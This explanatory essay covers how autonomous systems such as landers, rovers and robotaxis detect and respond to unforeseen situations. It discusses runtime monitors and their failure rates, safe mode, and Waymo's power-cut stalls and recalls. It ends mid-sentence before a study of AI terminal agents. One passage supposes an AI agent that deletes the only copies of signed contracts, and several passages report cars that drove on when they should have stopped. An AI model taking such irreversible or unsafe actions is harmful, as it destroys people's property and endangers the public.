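Engineers can plan for a specific risk once they have assessed it. If a probe has a 0.5% chance of tipping over on a steep slope, they can widen its legs, pick a flatter site, or accept the risk because wider legs would mean giving up an instrument. Kaplan and Garrick point out that a risk is acceptable only as part of an option whose costs and benefits compare well with those of the alternatives. Assessing the risk makes that comparison possible and lets managers later check whether the measures they paid for worked.

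The most useful step for an underappreciated risk is to recheck what everyone thinks they already know. Youngblood and Dezfuli propose that engineers write down in advance how the system should behave in normal operation, and reopen the safety argument whenever it behaves differently, even if no harm results. Under this rule, an eroded O-ring would have counted as evidence against the design, no matter how many flights had landed safely.

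Managers can accept an unmodelled risk only as part of a total that includes an allowance for causes they can't list. Engineers can't design a specific fix for it, but they can add general protection that doesn't depend on the cause. After the Columbia accident, NASA began photographing the Shuttle's surface in orbit so that astronauts could look for damage and try to repair it before re-entry. Foam strikes prompted the inspections, but Benjamin and colleagues note that the inspections also protected against micrometeoroids and orbital debris. They would also have caught a hole from a cause nobody had thought of, if it was where the cameras could see it.

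## Recognising that a situation is unforeseen

People could judge from photographs whether a Shuttle in orbit was damaged, but a probe in the last minutes of its descent has to rely on software for such judgements. No instrument measures novelty directly, so the software has to keep comparing measurements with expected values. Engineers call this runtime monitoring, and what it can detect depends on where the expected values come from.

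### What a monitor compares

The simplest monitors check a value against fixed limits, such as a battery temperature between 0 and 40 degrees. Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026) note in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection* that many spacecraft monitoring systems still work this way. Plausibility checks, such as the rule against negative altitudes proposed after Schiaparelli's crash, add limits based on physics. Engineers can test both kinds thoroughly, but an altimeter stuck at 600 metres will pass any range check even as the craft descends to the ground.

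A second instrument would expose the stuck altimeter, because the two readings would drift apart. With only two instruments, the software can detect a fault but can't tell which reading is wrong. With three, it can reject the reading that disagrees with the other two. This method fails when the instruments share a weakness. Two laser altimeters above the invented probe's dust cloud would agree, because both would measure the distance to the top of the cloud.

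Software can also compare each reading with the output of an internal model. Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, trained a small neural network to reproduce normal telemetry, the measurements a spacecraft sends home. When the network reproduces a stretch of data badly, the software raises an alarm. On one European mission, the method's precision, roughly the share of alarms that are correct, was 85%, but it found only 41% of the events. On a second mission with more variable data, a method based on clusters had 72% precision and found 62% of the events. The team retrains its models every month on the previous month's data, so monitoring can start in the second month of flight. However, a fault that develops slowly enough may enter the training data and start to look normal.

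Another approach is to train several models on the same data from different random starting points and check whether they disagree. The models usually agree on familiar inputs and may disagree on strange ones. But they can all make the same mistake, because they learned from the same examples. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, also argue that such disagreement reflects uncertainty about which known label to choose. More training data reduces that uncertainty but doesn't make new kinds of object any rarer.

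Out-of-distribution detection measures how far an input lies from the training data, often using features a neural network has learned. Li and colleagues trained a network on pictures of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then tested whether this distance could pick out dogs. A random dog picture scored as further from the training data than a random familiar picture only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Features that separate cats from trucks don't necessarily separate cats from dogs. Methods based on a network's confidence also did badly. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones on average. Larger models trained on more varied data do better, but Li and colleagues still found errors that no method of this kind could remove.

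### Three monitors on a runway camera

Each comparison misses some unforeseen situations, so engineers can combine several. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) combines three monitors for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken by a landing aircraft. The first checks the aircraft's position and angles against the operational design domain. The second compares four properties of the picture, such as brightness, with those of the training images. The third checks whether the network's internal values resemble those seen during correct detections.

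The network made errors on about 20% of 2,212 simulated images. Each monitor alone caught between a fifth and a quarter of those errors, and all three together caught nearly half. Together, they also rejected 31% of the whole set even though the network had read those images correctly, which is about three correct readings rejected for every error caught. Dario and colleagues conclude that such monitors make a system unavailable too often for safety-critical use.

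A second experiment, with degraded images, shows that a network can still handle some unfamiliar images. When the team added mild random noise, the monitor that checked image properties rejected almost every image. It caught every error, but the network could still find the runway in about two thirds of the images. With severe noise, the network failed on 82% of images, and the monitor that checked its internal values caught fewer than 6% of those failures. The noise that caused the failures also affected the values this monitor relied on.

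### A broken sensor, a wrong estimate or a surprising world

Even a correct alarm doesn't identify the cause. Khan and colleagues describe a drone that uses a barometer to hold an altitude of 10 metres. When the reading rises to 11 metres, the drone should descend if a gust has lifted it but stay where it is if the change is due to sensor noise.

A surprising reading on the probe has at least three possible explanations. Suppose the probe's estimated altitude is 600 metres, but its laser altimeter reads 540. The probe also carries a radar, which works on a different principle.

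| What has happened | Suitable response | Evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The altimeter has failed | Ignore the altimeter | The radar still reads 600 |
| The estimate has drifted | Correct the estimate | The radar also reads 540, and the gap has grown steadily since the last correction |
| The probe is over a hill | Keep both and change the landing plan | The radar also reads 540, and the gap changes as the ground passes below |

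The software on Schiaparelli and HAKUTO-R accounted only for sensor failure. In this case, the radar can be used to rule out a faulty altimeter, but the software needs the history of the readings to distinguish a drifting altitude estimate from a hill.

The radar is valuable because its failures are largely independent of the altimeter's. If each gives a false reading in one descent out of 1,000, independent failures would coincide in only one out of a million. Two altimeters of the same design would fail together far more often when dust can cause false readings in both.

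Persistence also helps, but it rules out only brief faults. An electrical glitch usually disappears by the next reading, whereas the readings caused by a hill or a broken sensor can continue. A common method adds up small prediction errors over time and raises an alarm when the total passes a limit. *Adaptive Multi-Mode Out-of-Distribution Detection for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) applied it to software that predicts how other road users will move. Detection took 8.2 time steps on average when the detector had an exact description of the errors to expect after the change, and 12.4, about 50% longer, when it had none. The false-alarm rate stayed stable. The extra delay matters much more in a six-minute descent than on a long cruise.

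The probe could also test its altimeter by tilting. If it tilts by 10 degrees over level ground, a working altimeter's reading should rise from 540 to about 548 metres, while a stuck one will still read 540. The test uses fuel and time, and the probe can run it only when tilting is safe.

Software that merges all its evidence into one "strangeness" score loses information it needs to recognise an unforeseen situation. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that different changes in the data can produce exactly the same distribution of a single score, so no threshold can separate them. Unusual readings may also be harmless. In the European telemetry, experts labelled 31 anomalies and 613 rare but normal events on the second mission.

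### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one situation in 10,000 is novel, and a detector catches 99% of novel situations while raising a false alarm in 1% of ordinary ones. In a million situations, 100 are novel and the detector catches 99 of them. The other 999,900 produce 9,999 false alarms. Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms, about 1%, are real.

In general, if *π* is the share of situations that are novel, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false-alarm rate, then

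share of alarms that are real = *πd* / (*πd* + (1 − *π*)*f*)

The detector in the example is right about 99% of situations, but 99% of its alarms are false. *Addressing the Pitfalls of Image-Based Structural Health Monitoring* (2024), a paper on automated inspection of structures, uses the term "base-rate fallacy" for the common mistake of assuming that an alarm from an accurate detector is probably right.

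The same problem occurs with real telemetry. Nguyen and colleagues tested a statistical detector whose threshold was the 99.9th percentile of its scores on earlier data. With a reading every 10 seconds, such a threshold would flag about nine readings a day even if nothing changed. On the full set of channels from one mission, the detector found 46% of the events, but only 0.7% of its alarms were correct. On a small set of channels from another mission, every alarm was correct, but the detector found fewer than 7% of the events. A neural network tested on the first mission found 63% of the events, and 83% of its alarms were correct. However, it had learned from labelled examples of past anomalies, so its results are weaker evidence of how well it would detect new kinds of anomaly.

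In the worked example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.01% for half the alarms to be real. Raising the threshold can lower the rate that far, but the detector then misses more novel situations. If it caught only half of them at the new threshold, it would miss 50 of the 100 novel situations, and a third of its alarms would be real.

A second detector with the same error rates is a better solution if its errors are independent of the first detector's. Requiring both to raise an alarm would leave 98 real alarms and 100 false ones. Combining detectors without considering their false alarms can make the results worse, as *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) found with software that recognises AI-generated images. If 1% of images were AI-generated, 57% of one detector's alarms would be correct, compared with 13% for an ensemble whose false-alarm rate was more than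 nine times higher.

That work recommends setting thresholds from one's own base rate. This is hard for novelty because nobody knows before release how often novel situations will occur. After release, a fleet's log can provide a rough figure. If the Good-Turing estimate is that 0.2% of situations are of unseen kinds, about 17% of the example detector's alarms would be real.

The right threshold for an alarm also depends on the response it triggers. A 1% chance of a real problem can justify taking another photograph, but it rarely justifies abandoning a mission. It makes sense to use a low threshold for responses that barely disrupt the mission and a much higher one for responses that disrupt it severely.

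*Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) warns that false alarms overload staff, reduce their trust and can lead them to ignore real events. An operator who has investigated a hundred alarms and found one real problem has good reason to investigate only some of the later ones. If the operator then checks one alarm in ten, the detector and operator together catch about 10% of novel situations, even though the detector still flags 99% of them.

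### Limits on learning to detect anything new

Better algorithms can't remove all of these errors. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied a learner that has to find a rule for recognising novel situations from examples of normal ones alone. They counted the task as learnable if, with enough examples, the learner would come close to the best rule available, whatever the novel situations turned out to be. They proved that no algorithm can do this in general.

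One obstacle to recognising an unforeseen situation is that it can produce the same sensor readings as a normal one. Suppose a sudden drop of 60 metres in the altimeter reading can come from a hill, which is normal, or from dust, which is novel. The best rule is to call the drop normal if dust is rare and novel if dust is common. Records of normal descents show how often hills occur but contain nothing about dust, so collecting more of them doesn't help to decide which to call it.

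Fang and colleagues also proved that the task can be impossible when normal and novel inputs never overlap, because many different boundaries fit the same normal examples. For one standard type of neural network, the task is learnable in that case only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but there are too many possible images for this to help much in practice. An extended version, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), reports similar limits for a measure that doesn't depend on choosing a threshold.

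The same work also shows that detection is possible in some cases, for example when novel images differ clearly from normal ones in both content and style. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) uses a weaker definition of learnability, under which the number of examples needed can vary from case to case without a limit fixed in advance. Even under this definition, a lack of overlap between normal and novel inputs does not guarantee that detection is possible, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. Detection becomes possible if a known minimum distance separates the two.

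Suppose no novel situation ever produces a temperature within 5 degrees of a normal one. The software can then accept any reading within 5 degrees of a normal reading it has already recorded, and flag everything else. It will never miss a novel reading, and its false alarms will become rarer as it records more normal readings.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors may do well in practice because real data often have convenient properties of this sort. That is plausible, but the 5 degrees is an assumption about situations nobody has recorded, so normal data can't confirm it. *Learning to Test* (2026) proves a related result about two systems that behave identically in all the conditions covered by the original data and differently elsewhere. If only one is acceptable in the new conditions, a test that uses only the original data and a description of the new conditions is no more likely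 to reject the bad system than the good one.

Detectors that keep learning during a mission must adapt to harmless changes, such as dust slowly gathering on a camera lens, without learning to accept real novelty. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) calculates a worst-case limit for detectors that nobody corrects. If novel cases contaminate 10% of the incoming data and the detector must keep false alarms below 1%, it can guarantee only about 9% of the detections that a fully informed detector would make. Occasional corrections from a person can therefore help more than a better algorithm.

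### Familiar inputs with a new meaning

Unforeseen situations are hardest for a monitor to recognise when nothing looks unusual. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes changes in the inputs from concept shift, in which the distribution of inputs, *p*(*x*), stays the same but *p*(*y* | *x*), the probability that *y* is the correct interpretation of input *x*, changes.

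Suppose an AI agent tidies a company's files every night and deletes whatever is in a folder called "old". One day an employee starts keeping the only copies of signed contracts there. The folder's name is the same, and the files have the same sizes and formats as before. A detector that examines only these inputs will raise alarms just as often as before, however good it is, because they don't show that the deletion would now destroy the only copies of the contracts.

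Detecting the change requires information from outside the input. The agent could check whether anyone has recently opened the files, or a person could review a sample of its decisions. Otherwise the first sign may be a consequence, such as a complaint about a missing contract. Monitoring consequences is useful when the damage is small or reversible, but it can't protect against a first mistake that can't be undone.

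A check of single altitude readings would miss the probe's dust cloud, because a reading of 2 metres occurs in every simulated landing. But a probe can't descend from 40 metres to 2 in an instant, so the sequence of readings shows that something is wrong. Monitors that keep a history can therefore detect some situations that look normal one reading at a time.

### Surprises that scientists want

On a scientific mission, an unexpected observation may be the most valuable result. Mars rovers carry software called AEGIS (Autonomous Exploration for Gathering Increased Science), which chooses rocks to examine when scientists on Earth aren't in contact. It finds candidate rocks in a camera image, ranks them and points an instrument at the best. On the Curiosity rover, the instrument is ChemCam, which vaporises a little of the rock with a laser and determines the rock's composition from the light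 given off.

Scientists decide beforehand how the software ranks targets. They assign a value to each terrain feature (*Machine Learning for Mars Exploration*, 2021), and the criteria on the Perseverance rover include rock size, shape and brightness (*Endurance Science Workshop 2023 Final Report*, 2025). The software works very well within these limits. *AI for Science in Space* (2026) reports that AEGIS on Curiosity selected the preferred material more than 93% of the time over 2.5 kilometres of new terrain, compared with about 24% expected without intelligent targeting. AEGIS also raised ChemCam's output from 256 to 327 collections per Martian day, about 28%, according to *Onboard Science Instrument Autonomy for the Detection of Microscopy Biosignatures* (2023).

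The 93% measures how often the software found what scientists had already decided to look for. If they prefer large, pale rocks, a small, dark one of an unknown kind will rank near the bottom, however important it is. Scientists may still notice it when the images reach Earth, but by then the rover may have driven on, and going back uses time planned for something else. *AI for Science in Space* leaves it to scientists to decide whether to follow up an unexpected observation.

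Designers could instead have the system rank highest whatever differs most from previous observations. But some of the strangest objects in a rover's images will be shadows or parts of the rover itself. Astronomers have a comparable problem when they search for rare explosions whose light resembles that of common ones. *Catching Disguised Transients with ASTRANet* (2026) tested detectors on 289 spectra (measurements of light by wavelength) from rare objects. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a version trained without examples of rare objects caught 34%. Training on other rare spectra and accepting an alarm from any of three detectors raised this to 84%, but also raised the false-alarm rate to about 3%. The improvement came partly from training on rare examples, which a rover looking for something entirely new would not have.

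False alarms do less harm here than in a landing, since a wasted observation uses only some time and energy. A rover could therefore use a tenth of its observations on rocks chosen at random. If one rock in 500 belonged to an unknown kind, 100 random choices would have about an 18% chance of including at least one. A ranking that always put such rocks last would almost never select them.

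## Stopping, waiting and asking for help

An alarm often doesn't show what caused it, but the machine still has to respond. A driver who smells burning pulls over before looking for the source. Spacecraft and driverless cars have similar fallbacks, in which they stop their current activity, stay stable and wait for people to work out what went wrong.

### Safe mode

A spacecraft usually enters safe mode in several steps. The software detects a symptom, such as an unresponsive computer or a battery draining too fast. It cancels the commands in progress, since one of them may have caused the trouble. It may switch to a backup computer, and it turns off nonessential instruments. It then points any solar panels at the Sun and an antenna at Earth. Finally, it sends basic data at a low rate and waits for instructions.

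The same steps can deal with a stuck valve, a cosmic ray or a programming error that nobody imagined, so engineers can test one response thoroughly instead of writing one for each cause. This works well in deep space, where a craft that stops its activities keeps coasting and has almost nothing to hit, so a false alarm does little more than delay the mission.

NASA's New Horizons entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before it was due to fly past Pluto. Its main computer had become overloaded while compressing stored data and writing the flyby commands to memory at the same time. The software switched to the backup computer, and controllers lost contact for about 80 minutes. Signals took four and a half hours each way, so controllers had to wait nine hours for a reply to each command. The engineers found the cause, reloaded the commands and resumed observations on 7 July. They gave up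 about 30 planned observations, none of them a high priority.

The fallback worked although the engineers had not foreseen the overload, but its success also depended on timing. New Horizons could not slow down, so it kept approaching Pluto at about 14 kilometres per second while safe mode suspended its work. If the same fault had occurred an hour before closest approach, the first command from Earth would have arrived about eight hours after the spacecraft passed Pluto.

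For the nine days around the flyby, the team therefore replaced ordinary safe mode. If a fault occurred, the software was to restart what it could and rejoin the planned sequence of observations. This put the spacecraft at greater risk from an undiagnosed fault, but waiting would have meant missing the observations that were the purpose of the mission.

NASA's Juno could wait because its orbit around Jupiter would bring it back for another close pass. It entered safe mode in October 2016, about 13 hours before a close pass, and collected no science data during that pass. The next pass came 53 days later.

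### The minimal risk condition and remote assistance

The equivalent for an automated car is the minimal risk condition. SAE's standard J3016 describes it as a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car might pull into a parking space, stop on the shoulder or, at worst, brake to a halt in its lane. Under the standard's levels of automation, a level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, must reach this state without human help, while a level 3 car can rely on a person in the driver's seat to take over.

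The definition leaves open how safe the stopped state has to be. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, wants to add a minimum standard. He writes that level 3 is arguably the more accurate label for a car that pauses in a live traffic lane to wait for help, in a way no human driver would.

Many robotaxis can request help before they abandon a trip. Insurance Journal (2025) describes how Waymo's human "fleet response" agents answer queries from the driving software in certain situations. An agent might confirm that a junction is clear or suggest a way round an obstacle, but the software still drives the car. This works only if an agent is free and the connection is working.

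The rules differ by country. The new UN regulation on fully automated driving will probably take effect in early 2027, because the treaty behind it gives countries six months after formal notice to object. An older UN regulation, No. 157, already covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways with a person ready to take over. If that person doesn't respond within ten seconds of a request to take over, the car must begin slowing to a stop with its hazard lights on.

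The United States is not a party to that treaty. The California Public Utilities Commission's (CPUC) *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) explains that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether and where driverless cars may operate. The CPUC regulates the passenger service and requires a plan for keeping riders safe. Under rules that took effect in July 2026, companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* adds that officials can order a fleet to leave or avoid an area within two minutes.

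### What "when in doubt, stop" assumes

The advice to stop when in doubt depends on four premises:

1. A safe state exists.
2. The machine can reach it.
3. The state stays safe while the machine waits.
4. Help comes in time.

New Horizons met all four conditions on 4 July, but the hypothetical moon probe, 400 metres above the surface, meets none. It can be stable only on the ground, and landing safely is the task that has gone wrong. If it hovered, it would run out of fuel, as HAKUTO-R did, long before help could come from Earth. Some spacecraft can back away from danger, as OSIRIS-REx could at its asteroid, but a lander that has used most of its fuel usually can't climb back to orbit.

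Robotaxis fall somewhere in between. A parked car is in a safe state, and on a quiet street a robotaxi can usually find somewhere to park. On a freeway with no shoulder, or in a queue of other stopped robotaxis, it may have to stop in a traffic lane. Stopping there can endanger its passengers if another driver fails to notice the car, and can endanger other people if it blocks an ambulance. Whether the third premise holds therefore depends on whose safety is considered.

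The advice also works only if the software detects a reason to stop. In 2025 and 2026, some Waymo cars stopped for too long, and others drove on when they should have stopped.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025 a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But in some cases the software sends a request to a remote assistant to confirm that the car can proceed, and the car waits for the answer.

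In the timeline that Waymo (2026) gave the state's regulators, the first signals failed at about noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above the usual number and answers slowed. Some cars stood waiting at junctions, which added to the congestion. At about 5:55 p.m., the company suspended its service and began to park the cars or call them back.

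Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulators' definition of needing outside help. This total includes stops with other causes, such as ordinary traffic. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself. The local transport agency, SFCTA, describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to count each stop as a separate car.

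The cars got through most of the dark signals. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports more than 7,000 successful crossings that day. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have made well over 5,000 crossings without a long stop.

A small share of failures still seriously harmed the city's emergency response. According to SFCTA, at least three Waymo cars hindered emergency services, delaying an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on the way to two fires, including the one at the substation. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that the city's dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that one dispatcher was on hold for 53 minutes, more than 100 times the limit California later imposed.

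Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. That is broadly right, but the software and the operation are hard to separate. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment, out of caution, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. The rule was sensible for a single car, but it failed because hundreds of cars followed it at once and the assistants could not keep up.

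### A queue of robotaxis

This can happen quickly. For example, a hypothetical fleet has 800 cars in one city and 10 remote assistants. If each request takes an assistant one minute, they can answer 10 requests a minute.

On an ordinary day, each car asks for help about once every four hours. 800 cars therefore make about 3.3 requests a minute (800 / 240), which keeps the assistants busy a third of the time. Because the cars run into problems independently, fewer than one minute in a thousand has more than 10 requests.

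Then the power fails, and each moving car needs help every 20 minutes. At first, 40 requests arrive each minute and only 10 get an answer, so the queue grows by 30 cars a minute. The growth slows because a waiting car makes no new requests. If *W* cars are waiting, the queue stops growing when

(800 − *W*) / 20 = 10

which gives *W* = 600. Three quarters of the fleet is then standing still, and each car waits about an hour for an answer that takes a minute to give. More than 370 cars have stopped within the first 20 minutes.

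Doubling the number of assistants reduces the number of stopped cars to 400 and the wait to 20 minutes. Reducing demand works better. If the cars receive a message that the whole area has lost power and then each request help only once every 160 minutes, five requests arrive each minute and the 10 assistants can handle them with little delay.

Real fleets can do worse than this example, which assumes that a stopped car doesn't affect the others. Smith noticed that some robotaxis in San Francisco were blocking other robotaxis. An assistant who answers requests in the order they arrive may spend a minute clearing a car to proceed while the car in front of it is still waiting. Smith suggests that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests may cause longer delays than the shortage of assistants alone would.

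KQED reported in March 2026 that Waymo had 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars. That ratio is reasonable if the cars need help at different times. But the cars run the same software, so a situation that stops one is likely to stop every other car that meets it. A fleet's developer therefore has to estimate how often cars will need help at the same time, as well as how often each one will need it.

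Shared software also makes repairs easier, since one update can correct every car. Waymo has added an alert for sudden increases in requests about unlit traffic lights, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. These changes would help in another power cut, but would do less in an earthquake that blocked roads and cut the data connection, because the cars would need help with different problems and might not receive it. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the December power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic lights, and warns that hundreds of stopped cars could block emergency services in a disaster.

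Regulators have only partly dealt with this risk. San Diego's transit agency objected to Waymo's expansion in California because stalled cars might block its trolley tracks, and cited the San Francisco power cut. CPUC staff asked Waymo for its procedures during major disruptions, but ruled that the objection was outside their review because the DMV is responsible for road safety. They approved the expansion in August 2026. The DMV had approved the larger area on 21 November 2025, a month before the power cut.

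### Cars that drove on

Waymo's recalls mostly concern the opposite mistake, failing to stop when the vehicle should. In December 2025 it recalled software that could drive past a stopped school bus. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with the federal road-safety agency, says that this fault had caused no collisions. The recall covers software in use between a release on 20 August and another on 5 November, which suggests that an update introduced the fault.

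On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to an impassable flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The resulting recall covered 3,791 vehicles whose software, according to NHTSA (2026), might let them slow down for standing water but then drive into it rather than stop. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) cites CNN's investigation of a case where a Waymo car entered floodwater with a passenger on board, who got out through a window.

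Waymo had longer-lasting trouble with freeway construction zones. On 11 April 2026 a car in Phoenix failed to respond to signs closing a ramp. CBT News reports eight more events in Phoenix on 19 April, and says seven cars entered a construction zone in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May. Waymo paused its freeway service a few days later. The day before that pause, it had suspended all service in four southern cities because of extreme weather and flooding (SFist, 2026). In June it recalled 3,871 vehicles because of the problems in construction zones.

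The problem came back, with Waymo's cars having eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. The company reported no collisions or injuries in any of them. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back traffic on a freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

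California's DMV banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. The department's spokesman said their repeated entries into active construction zones posed an "imminent hazard to public safety". KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows the department that it has corrected the problem. Waymo then paused freeway trips everywhere. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto's *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (2026).

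On 20 November Waymo announced two recalls, each of which appears to cover its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes, and Waymo was still working on a permanent fix at the end of the month. The other concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when a person was directing traffic by hand. Waymo had corrected that fault with a software update before it filed the recall.

The pause works like safe mode for a fleet. Before it had a full solution, the company stopped the activity that had gone wrong, and the cars could keep working on other roads. This fallback meets the four premises far more easily than a car in a closed lane does, but it begins only after somebody notices a pattern across many cars.

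### What was unmodelled and what was known

Most of these situations were familiar to human drivers and to anyone who designs a driverless car:

| Situation | What the cars did | Whether it was known |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped school bus | Drove past | Known, and covered by traffic law |
| Flooded road | Slowed, then drove into the water | A known weather hazard |
| Closed freeway lanes | Entered and kept driving | Known to Waymo from April 2026 at the latest |
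| Person directing traffic | Failed to stay stopped | Known, and common at large events and power cuts |
| Rolling police roadblock | Tried to overtake | A routine police method, though Waymo may not have modelled it |
| Dark signals across a city | Waited for overloaded assistants | The signals were known, but the surge in requests was missing or badly underestimated |

The first four situations were known but handled badly. A known situation can still contain details that no test included, such as an unusual arrangement of cones. But by November, Waymo could already have learned from that spring's 16 incidents in closed freeway lanes, and from a pause and a recall.

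The roadblock is harder to classify. Police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all lanes to hold back traffic. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused the first time he met one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police car. A driver can respond safely without understanding what the police are doing. Staying behind the police would also have been a good general fallback for the Waymo car, but its software made it overtake.

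The surge in requests during the power cut is the best candidate for an unmodelled risk, but it was foreseeable. Smith and Matt Wansley had called for emergency planning that covered overwhelmed remote assistants and lost communications. In late 2024, a federal advisory committee had recommended emergency plans for transport. Waymo's director of product management told San Francisco's supervisors that the company analysed demand for assistance in great detail. Waymo has not published enough for outsiders to tell whether that analysis included a citywide power cut and underestimated the risk, or left the risk unmodelled.

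### The case for stopping

Waymo told CNN that these incidents were a tiny fraction of its millions of rides. Rivers cites the company's claim that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. KQED cites its claim that in San Francisco they had 88% fewer crashes causing serious injury or worse than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If the lower figure is right, the known delays to emergency services would have to be far more harmful than the record suggests to outweigh that benefit.

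However, crash rates don't show whether the cars stop too readily. A blocked ambulance doesn't count as a crash, and the rates depend on the whole driving system, not just its rule for stopping. A fleet with fewer needless stops might have the same low crash rate.

For a single car, stopping is usually the lesser harm. Suppose a car unsure about a junction has a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing someone if it proceeds. If it waits, it delays 20 people by two minutes each. Over 10,000 stops, the delays add up to about 280 days, whereas one death could take away 40 years of life. Stopping is better by a factor of about 50, even if we crudely count a day of waiting as being as bad as a day of life lost.

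Now suppose that the same stop adds to a traffic jam and delays 500 people by an hour. Over 10,000 stops, the delays total about 570 years, not counting the harm to anyone waiting for an ambulance. The car's sensor readings of the junction are the same in both cases. To choose well, its software needs the number of other cars that have already stopped, which no camera or laser on the car can measure.

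## Acting without a tested plan

Unlike a robotaxi that stops in a bad place, the hypothetical moon probe cannot stop or wait for an answer from Earth if its altimeter readings stop making sense during the descent. Continuing the normal descent is also untested, because the engineers tested it only in conditions that no longer hold.

### Detecting, characterising and adapting

Researchers on open-world learning study machines whose surroundings change after training. They usually divide the response into detecting that something has changed, characterising the change, and adapting the machine's behaviour. Following these steps, the probe would notice that the altimeter reading is impossible, work out that dust is reflecting the laser, and finish the descent with the accelerometers and a timer.

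In *Open-World Learning for Radically Autonomous Agents*, Langley (2019) called for agents that can respond to sudden, long-term changes. He argued that researchers had studied each of the necessary abilities separately but had not combined them in one system. The US military's research agency, DARPA (2019), announced a programme with a similar aim, SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). The programme began in November 2019 and was due to run until 2023, according to USC Viterbi's *Want to teach an AI novelty* (2020).

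SAIL-ON had some teams create the novelties and others build the agents, which made it harder for a team to prepare its agent for particular surprises. *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023) lists the programme's eight kinds of novelty: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events.

*Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties* (2021) describes a SAIL-ON test that used the board game Monopoly. An independent evaluator ran trials of 100 games against three standard opponents, introducing a change during one game and keeping it for the rest. One team's agent won 76% of games without novelty. With three types of novelty at three levels of difficulty, it detected between 32% and 90% of the changes, depending on the type and level, and won between 29% and 94% of games.

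Higher detection rates did not always come with more wins. The agent detected the hard version of one type of change in only 32% of trials but won 82% of games. It detected the hard version of another type in 48% of trials but won only 29% of games, little more than the 25% expected for each of four equal players. An agent can therefore cope with a change it hasn't noticed if its strategy happens to suit the new conditions, while detecting a change doesn't ensure that it finds a good response.

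Detecting novelty seems to matter more for people. *NovPhy* (2023) gave human players physics puzzles with eight kinds of novelty in five settings, and they scored above 80% in most of the 40 combinations. In some combinations, players who took longer to notice the change adapted less well.

Scores in such tests also reflect a judgement about how cautious an agent should be. *Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) describes a scenario in which an agent scored 1 for a win, 0.5 for a justified decision to abort and 0 for a failure. An agent with probability *p* of winning can expect a score of *p* if it continues, so it should abort whenever *p* is below 0.5. That threshold would be wrong for the probe, which gains nothing by aborting.

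### AI agents in a changed terminal

The most detailed evidence on current AI agents comes from *When Successful Strategies Fail* (Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues, September 2026). The researchers tested agents that work in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. They paired each ordinary task with a version in which something had changed without notice.

To make each pair of ordinary and altered tasks, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solve the ordinary task and then list what the solution relied on, such as permission to write to a certain folder. The model then altered the computer so that one of those assumptions failed, but kept the instructions and success criteria the same. The researchers kept an altered task only if the original reference solution now failed, an adapted one worked, and GPT-5.5 succeeded in at least one of eight new attempts.

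They gave seven models five attempts at each task. The average success rates were:

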